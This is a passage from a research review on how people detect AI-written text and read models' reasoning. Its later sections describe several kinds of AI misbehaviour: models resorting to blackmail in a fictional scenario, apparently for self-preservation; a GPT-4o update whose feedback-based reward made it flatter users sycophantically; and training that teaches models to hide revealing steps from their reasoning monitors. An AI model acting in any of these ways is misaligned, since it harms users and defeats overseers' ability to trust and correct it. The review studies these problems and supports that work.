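Pangram, the most accurate automatic detector in Russell's experiments, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so 3% means a single excerpt, and Pangram's true rate could be as high as 17%, which would still be a large drop. A language model wrote the text in both cases, so Pangram must have learned to detect the habits of ordinary assistants rather than machine authorship as such.

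Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change in preference to the loss of such habits, especially clichés. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers liked an excerpt less if Pangram was more confident that AI had written it. Cliché density accounted for 16% of this relationship, and three measured features together accounted for 25%, so most of it remains unexplained. Fine-tuning also taught the model how each author writes, which could have changed the judges' preference even if a few clichés had remained.

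The experiment does not show which stage of training produced the habits, because GPT-4o had already been through post-training and new training on novels could hide a habit from any earlier stage. The experiment does show that supervised training on human prose need not produce chatbot prose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning could raise or lower the variety of a model's output towards that of the target text, depending on the model and the data. The OLMo results are consistent with this, since the supervised version came closest to the human authors in strong emotion and preference tuning moved the model away again.

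Some habits may also survive fine-tuning. The researchers gave the models a detailed description of what should happen in each excerpt, so the models had no chance to choose a tidy plot, explain the theme or name a character Elias. The story features that *StoryScope* measured might still identify a whole story by a fine-tuned model as machine-written.

It is also unclear whether experienced readers would be fooled as easily as Pangram, which relies on its own training examples. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI excerpts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. But the blind comparisons had asked them only about quality and style, not who had written each excerpt.

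## Suspicion of AI writing outside the laboratory

Participants in a detection experiment know that some texts come from a machine, and can usually guess that about half do. Someone reading a gardening book or a colleague's post has no such hint, so they have to become suspicious on their own.

### Accusations in book reviews

For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored how prominently each review claimed that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted scores of at least 5 out of 10 as accusations. Thirty-eight reviews (4.4%) met this threshold, although two of them did not mention AI authorship. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books and 0.8% for American history books. Three books drew all 13 accusations in the generative AI category.

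Of the 36 real accusations, eight were based mainly on prose style, seven mainly on shallow content, and seven came with no reason. Some reviewers had evidence outside the prose, such as odd illustrations or an author who did not seem to exist. Others cited bad grammar and poor editing, whereas Russell's experienced readers took faultless grammar as a sign of AI.

At least two accusations were wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer wrote that such a book "read like copied from ChatGPT", which was probably a complaint about quality.

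Dibia suggests that a book's subject can lead readers to suspect AI authorship. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% for non-technical books. But the published counts imply that at least nine of the 16 reviews that make up the 13.0% are of the same three books. If those books do contain AI text, their readers may simply have noticed it.

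The study cannot measure accuracy because nobody knows who wrote most of the books. Running a detector on them would not reliably show who did, since the detector Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts by models fine-tuned on an author's work. If a detector and a reviewer disagreed, either could be wrong.

Dibia sampled critical reviews that other customers had found helpful, and readers who suspected nothing had no reason to mention AI, so 4.4% is not the share of readers who suspect AI either. The book with the most accusations had an average rating of 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews.

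### Opposite signs in different communities

Wikipedia editors can place a notice on an article they think contains AI text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,882 of these notices and surveyed 74 students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often suspect AI when a text does not suit its setting.

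Both groups could be right, since a chatbot may be too bland for a message to a friend and too enthusiastic for an encyclopaedia. But a person who misjudges the tone will look just as suspicious, and the study did not check who had written the texts. Three editors also placed about 70% of the notices, so the counts mostly reflect their habits. In 1,475 cases, the only reason an editor gave was a link to a noticeboard about suspected AI text, so the notice itself did not explain what made the text suspicious.

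Some accusations may not be sincere guesses about authorship. When the students read a short exchange in which one person answers another's opinion with "this feels very chatgpt", several thought the reply was meant to dismiss the opinion. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) examined 25 million comments on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, and found that the share of accusations using pejorative labels had risen more than tenfold on both sites since 2023.

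### LinkedIn posts

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Google's Gemma 3 revise each one, using four different prompts. Each of 214 LinkedIn users rated one original and three revised versions of other posts for trustworthiness and transparency. The researchers knew who had written each text, but they did not mention AI to readers until after the ratings, when they asked whether a person had written each post without AI.

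The revisions made no measurable difference to the ratings. On a five-point scale, average trustworthiness differed by 0.016 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

Participants showed a weak ability to detect AI revision, although the paper concludes that readers cannot detect it. They identified 49.1% of the posts correctly, but that figure counts "don't know" answers, 13.2% of the total, as failures. Among the remaining answers, participants thought AI had been involved in 50% of the revised posts and 25% of the originals, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, higher than the urologists' best score. Participants tended to assume a human author, which lowered their accuracy because three quarters of the posts were revised. The d′ estimate is rough because there were only six originals.

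At the end, participants said what they had based their ratings on. Those who agreed more strongly that they had considered whether a post sounded like AI tended to have rated the revised posts lower relative to the originals (r = −0.18 for trustworthiness and −0.15 for transparency). Some readers may therefore react to AI style before anyone mentions AI.

But a correlation of −0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation, and the researchers did not manipulate suspicion. Participants may have thought a post sounded like AI because they disliked it. They also answered after the detection task, so they may have reinterpreted their earlier ratings.

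### How often an accusation is right

If 5% of the texts a person reads are machine-written, then out of 1,000 texts, 50 come from a model and 950 from people. The table applies the error rates from Russell's first experiment and from the LinkedIn study to these counts, treating "don't know" as no accusation.

| Reader | Machine texts caught, of 50 | Human texts accused, of 950 | Accusations that are right |
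|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (92.7% and 4.0%) | 46 | 38 | 55% |
| LinkedIn users (43.0% and 22.4%) | 22 | 213 | 9% |
| Ordinary (56.7% and 51.7%) | 28 | 491 | 5% |

The experienced reader mistakes few human texts for machine-written ones, but there are 19 times as many human texts as machine-written ones, so almost half of the reader's accusations are wrong. An ordinary reader's accusations are hardly more accurate than random ones, which would be right 5% of the time.

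If half the texts were machine-written, 96% of the experienced reader's accusations would be right. If only 5% were machine-written, a reader who still caught 92.7% of them could wrongly accuse only about one human text in 390 for 95% of the accusations to be right.

The false positive rate for ordinary readers comes from an experiment that required a verdict on every article, so it does not mean that people accuse half of what they read. Someone who speaks up only when certain will make fewer accusations, but those accusations may not be much more accurate, since confidence was a poor guide in most of the experiments.

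### Who bears the errors

Failing to recognize a machine-written text harms honest competitors and anyone who relied on the text, while a false accusation harms someone who did nothing wrong. In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay (2026) describes regularly reporting students he suspected of using AI, then being falsely accused himself.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between writers. Suppose a reader wrongly accuses 20% of texts by the tenth of human authors whose style is closest to a model's, and 2.2% of texts by everyone else. The average is still 4%, but that tenth of authors receives half the false accusations. If the reader's mistakes are independent, each of these authors has an 89% chance of at least one false accusation in ten texts, compared with 20% for other authors.

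Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, measured whom people suspect of using AI when every text is human-written. In three experiments, about 940 Americans assessed press releases attributed to fictional freelancers and were told that some of the freelancers might have used AI. The researchers had edited half the texts by hand, making them wordier and replacing common words with rarer ones ("friendly villagers" became "affable villagers").

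The edited style clearly raised suspicion in two of the experiments, and in the third it did so mainly for men. So formal or elaborate wording can make readers suspect a human author of using AI, at least when it is as awkward as some of these edits.

The freelancer's apparent identity mattered less. Participants suspected 42.0% of texts under East Asian names and photos and 35.1% under white American ones (p = 0.029). The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that included writing style and its interaction with nationality, possibly because that analysis had less power to detect it. Style cannot explain the difference, because every participant saw both styles from both groups. Participants also suspected men more than women, but the difference between Black and white freelancers was not significant.

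Participants' willingness to hire a freelancer fell from about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text to about 40 when they were sure AI had. A poor impression of the writing may explain some of this drop, since it could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

Peer reviewers also connect AI style with an author's background. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed 76,453 reviews for a leading machine learning conference and interviewed 14 people involved in it. Reviewers criticised the writing more when authors worked in countries where English is less widely spoken, and this pattern changed little after ChatGPT appeared. Reviewers said in interviews that they now treated a ChatGPT-like style as a clue to an author's origins. In *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem*, Kucirkova recalls a reviewer's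 comment that she "did not sound like a human".

This is evidence of prejudice, but it does not show how often people falsely accuse non-native writers compared with native ones. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes the evidence on autistic writers as anecdotal, for both human readers and detectors.

The evidence about detection software is stronger, but it concerns a different kind of mistake. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors from around 2023 labelled more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. The detectors penalised plain, predictable wording, whereas Kadoma's participants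 became suspicious of elaborate wording, so a result about those detectors cannot show which writers human readers will accuse.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) adds that most comparisons of native and non-native writers mix differences in language skill with differences in topic and writing habits.

### When people start to write like models

A cue becomes weaker if human authors begin to use it too. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, compared 691 reports that Carnegie Mellon students wrote in 2021 and 2022 with 758 written for the same assignment in 2024 and 2025. In the later reports, present participle use rose by 0.93 standard deviations and average word length by 0.89, both towards the style of models. The verb "enhance" went from 14 uses to 122, and "underscore" from none to 35.

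The students may have pasted in text from a model, asked a model to polish their own, or picked up its style from things they had read. Colando and colleagues think direct use of a model is the most likely explanation. The changes were largest in the first and last fifths of the reports, roughly the introduction and conclusion. Students who had absorbed the style would presumably use it throughout, although the more technical sections may leave less room for it.

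If students are pasting in model output, "underscore" is still evidence that a model wrote part of the report, and more student reports now contain machine-written text. But if students have started using the word themselves, it will also appear in reports they wrote alone, and readers who treat it as evidence of a model will make more false accusations.

Published papers have the same ambiguity. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared about 20,000 computational linguistics papers from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to 2024. Authors increasingly wrote "utilize" instead of "use" and "subsequently" instead of "then". GPT-3.5 made similar changes when the researchers asked it to improve 3,000 older passages. They attribute the shift to the use of models, but people who imitated GPT-3.5 would make the same changes.

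The two explanations are easier to tell apart in unscripted speech, because nobody can paste text into a live conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined about 825,000 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. For each word ChatGPT favours, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT, using other words that had previously followed the same trend. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes of science and technology podcasts than expected. There was no such rise in sports podcasts.

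They also tested imitation directly in a picture-guessing game with 496 people. A chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. This shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot within minutes, but not how long the habit lasts.

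Imitation probably explains only a small part of the change in writing. "Delve" rose by 44% in the podcasts but 72-fold in biomedical abstracts, based on Juzek and Ward's figures. The comparison is loose because people speak less formally than they write, but a gap this large suggests that most of the new uses in abstracts came from text written by models.

A cue weakens more when human use of it rises more. In the invented example near the start, one appearance of a favourite AI word raised the probability of machine authorship from 10% to 66%. If human authors used the word 44% more often, that second figure would be 57%. If their use rose 7.6-fold, as the rate of "enhance" did in the students' reports, it would be 21%.

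Some writers are now moving away from the models' style. After peaking in mid-2024, "delve" fell below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. In Mak and Walasek's study of British psychology students, described by Colando and colleagues, eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025. The students may have been hiding their use of AI, but honest writers also have a reason to avoid these words. In the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, some authors report changing how they write so that their work isn't mistaken for a machine's.

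## Experiments on how people read a model's reasoning

Many recent models write step-by-step reasoning text before they answer, and researchers read it to check what the models are doing. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who can recognise a model's prose within a few sentences are also better at judging its reasoning text. But several studies have tested people on reasoning text alone, asking them to find an error, trace the cause of a sentence or decide whether to accept an answer.

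### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a reader, human or machine, can detect it from the text more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one property does not establish the other.

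In their first case study, the open model DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning reflects what drives the verdict. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. It chose the right label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

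The second study used questions with a hint from an authority. A monitor correctly identified the answers that had changed, but seven methods failed to isolate a compact mechanism in the model that produced the change. A rule based only on the final answers did just as well as the monitor, so the reasoning text may have contributed nothing. The case studies are fairly weak evidence, but the distinction between faithful and checkable reasoning does not depend on them, because a text can faithfully reflect a calculation that its reader cannot check.

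*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which is whether the reasoning is correct. If a model miscalculates 7 × 8 as 54 and then relies on the 54, its text is faithful but invalid. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts a text as legible if someone with the user's language skills can follow it, even if the reasoning is confused. Training can teach models to omit revealing steps from their reasoning text, which is a separate problem from whether people understand the steps that are there.

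### Which earlier sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, solved 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers picked a target sentence in a text, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. They used a temperature of 0, at which the software always picks the most probable token, so any change had to come from the deletion. They counted the deleted sentence as a cause only if the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original.

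They turned the results into 50 questions, each with exactly one right answer. For each question, participants read the text up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and chose the one whose absence would change the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the replacement sentence would begin.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. These are the marked sentences:

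- A notes that James is doing sprints.
- B repeats all the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres.
- C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D proposes to look at the components of the problem.

After one more sentence, the model writes the target: "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is C, because without it the model begins a different sentence: "So first, maybe I should find". Sentence B looks like the obvious cause because it contains the 60 meters, but the model can still find that distance in the problem if B is removed.

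The 80 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48%, and people who took longer over a question did no better. The 68 participants who already knew about reasoning text averaged 29% and the other 12 averaged 30%. Participants who used AI tools more often did not tend to score higher.

These questions were about general AI use, so the study did not test people like Russell's experienced readers, who recognised model prose after long practice. Such practice may not help with reasoning text, because readers never find out what the model would have written without a particular sentence.

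Russell's readers were far more accurate as a group than individually, but pooling helped much less in this test. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer. The body of the paper gives the accuracy of these popular answers as 40%, or 10 of the 25. The abstract gives 42%, which can't be right for this set because 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Someone guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time, so it is not certain that the popular answers were better than chance.

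Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that something drew participants to the wrong sentences.

### What deleting a sentence measures

Levy and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of reasoning text differs fundamentally from the way models use it. Some of their questions support a narrower conclusion. In one, a model calculates that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" When asked which earlier text this sentence depended on, people most often chose a calculation of the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening phrase, "Okay, let's see." Without that phrase, the model stated the total instead of questioning it. Readers could not be expected to predict this from the meaning of the words.

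Participants sometimes recognized when one sentence relied on the content of another. The most popular answer correctly linked a sentence about calculating 25% of 16 to the earlier sentence establishing that 16 students remained. But they also missed some connections of this kind. When a model multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four, it relied on the sentence giving the number of sheep in Seattle. Most people chose an earlier sentence about the factor of four, although the model had repeated that fact immediately before the multiplication.

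Using temperature 0 can also exaggerate small influences and hide large ones. Suppose a model gives 51% to one way of starting the next sentence and 49% to another. If deleting "Okay, let's see" reverses these figures, the output changes completely and the phrase counts as a cause. If deleting another sentence lowers the leading option from 95% to 55%, the output stays the same and that sentence does not count as a cause, though deleting it shifted the probability 20 times as much. The published results do not show how often such cases occurred.

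Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoid this problem by generating many continuations from the same point and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes. They also found that a model often restates a deleted idea later, so a single deletion may only postpone it. Artificial edits can mislead too. Inserting handwritten sentences or sentences from other texts hardly changed the model's decisions, but inserting sentences the model itself might have written at that point had much larger effects.

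This better method was used on four open models in a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences in their reasoning such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

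In another experiment, the researchers added a remark to the prompt that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected reasoning in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor, and copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the remark. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, so someone looking for a single sentence where the reasoning went wrong would often not find one.

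Some of these influences follow a pattern that people might learn. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences about planning or reconsidering influenced the later reasoning more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In the sprint example, someone who knew this pattern might have chosen sentence C because it is a planning sentence, but so is D.

The test of 80 people shows that readers are bad at predicting how a deletion will affect a particular later sentence, but it does not show whether they also misjudge which facts the final answer depends on. To find out, researchers could ask people to predict how deletions will change the answer, then compare their predictions with the answers in many continuations.

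### Finding errors

People are much better at spotting a false step, which they can check against the problem without knowing what drives the model. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They were right 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the same steps. Nine in ten of the available solutions contained an inserted error, so the study is a poor test of how often people flag correct reasoning.

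In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to read GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. When the reasoning was ordinary step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the inserted errors and flagged 7.7% of the correct texts, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.1. That is close to the 3.2 for Russell's experienced readers, although Lim's participants had no special training.

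The comparison favors the participants. The texts had only about four steps, and each participant saw all six versions of the same problem, some with an error and some without, so they could spot a wrong number by comparing versions. The percentages also match counts of 21 out of 22 flawed texts and 2 out of 26 correct ones, so a few different answers would change them a lot.

The same participants disagreed about which step in a text led most directly to the answer. For ordinary reasoning text, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha). Evidently, people can find errors without agreeing on how the argument works. Their preferences were also a poor guide to how well they found errors. They preferred the format that sets out a plan before carrying it out, but located only 57% of the errors in it.

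Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one model's reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture and a short text. They flagged 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an omission, but also 15.5% of the sound ones. These rates give d′ values of about 1.5, 1.4 and 0.7. An omission adds nothing false to the text, so readers have to work out for themselves what should be there. Omissions were also the most common kind of error in the study's analysis of unedited reasoning from six models.

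People who agreed with the model's verdict were less likely to report an error (r = −0.29). They may have read less critically, or noticing an error may have made them disagree.

People often consult a model because they cannot solve a problem themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of them correctly. Participants decided whether to accept each answer, and different groups saw different explanations. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, calculated from the published rates.

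| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, and that only seeing both sides improves their judgement. Their figures do not support this. The group that saw the full reasoning text accepted many more right answers than the group that saw only the answer, and hardly any more wrong ones. Its d′ was slightly higher than that of the group that saw both sides, and those two groups differed mainly in how willing they were to accept an answer. But each row is based on only about 190 judgements, so even the improvement over seeing the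 answer alone could be due to chance.

The summary may be the most realistic condition, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of the full reasoning text. The full text can also be too long to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said long texts overloaded them. Some checked the initial plan, others checked the key assumptions, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself.

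### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A model's reasoning can be invalid even when its answer is right, though a reader may assume otherwise. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step. They trained a small model only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations and then gave it longer problems. The share of correct answers that came with invalid reasoning was 0.5% at 15 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23 operations.

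About half of those 750 texts had correct arithmetic and defined every quantity before using it. The program found their errors, such as a step that used the wrong quantity, only by comparing the text with the problem. A reader who checked the text only for consistency would have missed them.

The 31.6% overstates how often a serious error leads to a right answer. The checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if it has the same value as the right one. Some answers are also right by chance, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22 and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. At that rate, chance would explain about half of the 750 cases.

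The researchers also trained a model on solutions in which about the first fifth was a random jumble of words and numbers. The model learned to write the same kind of jumble, and none of its reasoning was valid, but it was about as accurate as the model trained on clean solutions. The steps after the jumble were still well formed, and heavier scrambling reduced accuracy. Reasoning text can therefore help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it.

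Current leading models also make errors of this kind, but the errors seldom matter much. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 very hard physics questions, for 237 solutions in total. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the model corrected the error or abandoned that line of reasoning, the error concerned a side issue, or the answer did not depend on it. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer.

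One of these two was about whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

Even specialists have difficulty locating errors in such solutions. In a pilot study, six annotators judged 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. The 95.5% figure in the study of reasoning formats came from errors inserted into texts of about four steps, so it probably does not apply to difficult work.

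Information about the answer can also distort judgements of the reasoning, at least when the readers are AI models. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models flawed solutions with wrong answers. When the prompt falsely described the wrong answer as known to be correct, the models flagged errors 39 percentage points less often than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly without a reference answer. With the false one, it accepted the solution in 98 of them. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with people.

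### Strange language and wrong answers

Some reasoning text is barely recognisable as language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a passage by GPT-5 that includes the sentence "Ear illusions." They trace such language to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer and so puts no pressure on the wording before it. They measure the drift away from human language as

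LD(π) = E[D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Here P(· | x) is the distribution of human reasoning and answers to a prompt x, π(· | x) is the model's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model assigns less probability to what people would write. E is the average over prompts. They prove that drift has no upper limit under this kind of reinforcement learning but has one under supervised fine-tuning, where the model must match example texts.

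They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and infer that keeping reasoning readable will reduce performance. The proof does not establish this, because the measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people sometimes answer a question wrongly and the model almost never does, measured drift can grow without limit even if the model reasons in ordinary English.

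In their experiments, three small base models learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning and by supervised training. Other small models then tried to guess the answers from parts of the reasoning text, without seeing the questions. For Llama and Gemma, guessing was harder after reinforcement learning, even at similar accuracy, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen had gained much of its accuracy by learning to stop after its first answer, so the researchers suggest that strange language develops when a model has to learn something new. Three small models are not much evidence for this, and the experiments included no human readers.

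Strange language is not necessarily a sign of error. Some models switch between Chinese and English while reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing them to use one language lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 5.6 percentage points. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that the amount of switching had no significant effect on accuracy, although switching in bursts was associated with worse results.

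A reader might still notice a link between language mixing and wrong answers, because *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder problems. Suppose half the problems are hard, and a model mixes languages on 60% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones. Suppose also that it gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right, whether or not it mixes. Then 60% of its answers with mixed reasoning will be right, compared with 77% of the others. Mixing would be a useful warning only to readers who could not judge how hard a problem was.

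Difficulty may also explain why *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that correct reasoning texts tend to be shorter than incorrect ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that wrong answers were more common when failed attempts made up more of the text, but difficulty alone cannot explain this link, because deleting those attempts and letting the model continue improved its accuracy.

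A capable model can also produce text that people find hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning text as less interpretable than the three alternatives, which included summaries of the same text.

Hesitation also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is going wrong. In the experiment with the professor's remark, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt steered the model towards a wrong answer, so a reader who trusted the smoother text would have been misled. Researchers could test whether an impression of strangeness is useful by having people rate several reasoning texts, some leading to right answers and some to wrong ones. Using texts for the same question would hold difficulty constant.

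## Tone and style as warning signs about answers and behaviour

It is unclear whether strange reasoning text is a sign of a wrong answer, but in at least one case people sensed that a model was misbehaving before any measurement showed it. A reader might use a feel for style to identify who wrote a text, notice that a familiar model has changed, or judge whether an answer is true, and may be good at one of these tasks but poor at another. The evidence is strongest for identifying the author, which Russell's experienced readers did very well. But an assistant's usual style appears in both its right and wrong answers, so recognising it does not help to tell them apart.

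### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested such updates. Offline evaluations measured the model's performance on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, programming and chat. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company looked at their ratings and usage. Internal experts also talked to the model, which the company called a "vibe check".

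The update did well in the offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it. Employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), said users were also more likely to come back to it every day. But some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway on 24 and 25 April because users had responded well to it.

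Other users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". The model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

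The two accounts differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, the testers had found a specific fault that OpenAI already wanted ChatGPT to avoid.

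The training also helps explain why the A/B test missed the problem. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to collect them was likely to do well on it, while the testers' impressions were a more independent check.

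This problem extends beyond one update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which preference tuning increased some kinds of sycophancy, possibly because raters favour answers that agree with them.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and add tests for sycophancy. Its release process had included no such tests, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers therefore did better than measurements that did not cover sycophancy, and a suitable test might have caught the problem without anyone's intuition.

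### How much one case can show

The case shows that people who know a model well can notice a fault that a company's measurements miss, but not how often they are right. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, but in its account it did not report how testers felt about the others. If testers often feel that something is off, the warning in April was less informative than it looks in hindsight.

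Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers sense something wrong with 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the harmless ones. Only 23% of their warnings would then concern a faulty update. A warning would justify delaying the update for more testing, but not abandoning it. A company could measure these rates by recording testers' impressions before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

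Users' reactions to other changes in ChatGPT that year were a poor guide to whether the changes were harmful. In March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from delighted users who said the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had. The company later saw these emails as an early warning. The version it restored in April had sycophancy problems too. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-4o "too sycophantic and annoying" and blamed the last couple of updates, not just the latest.

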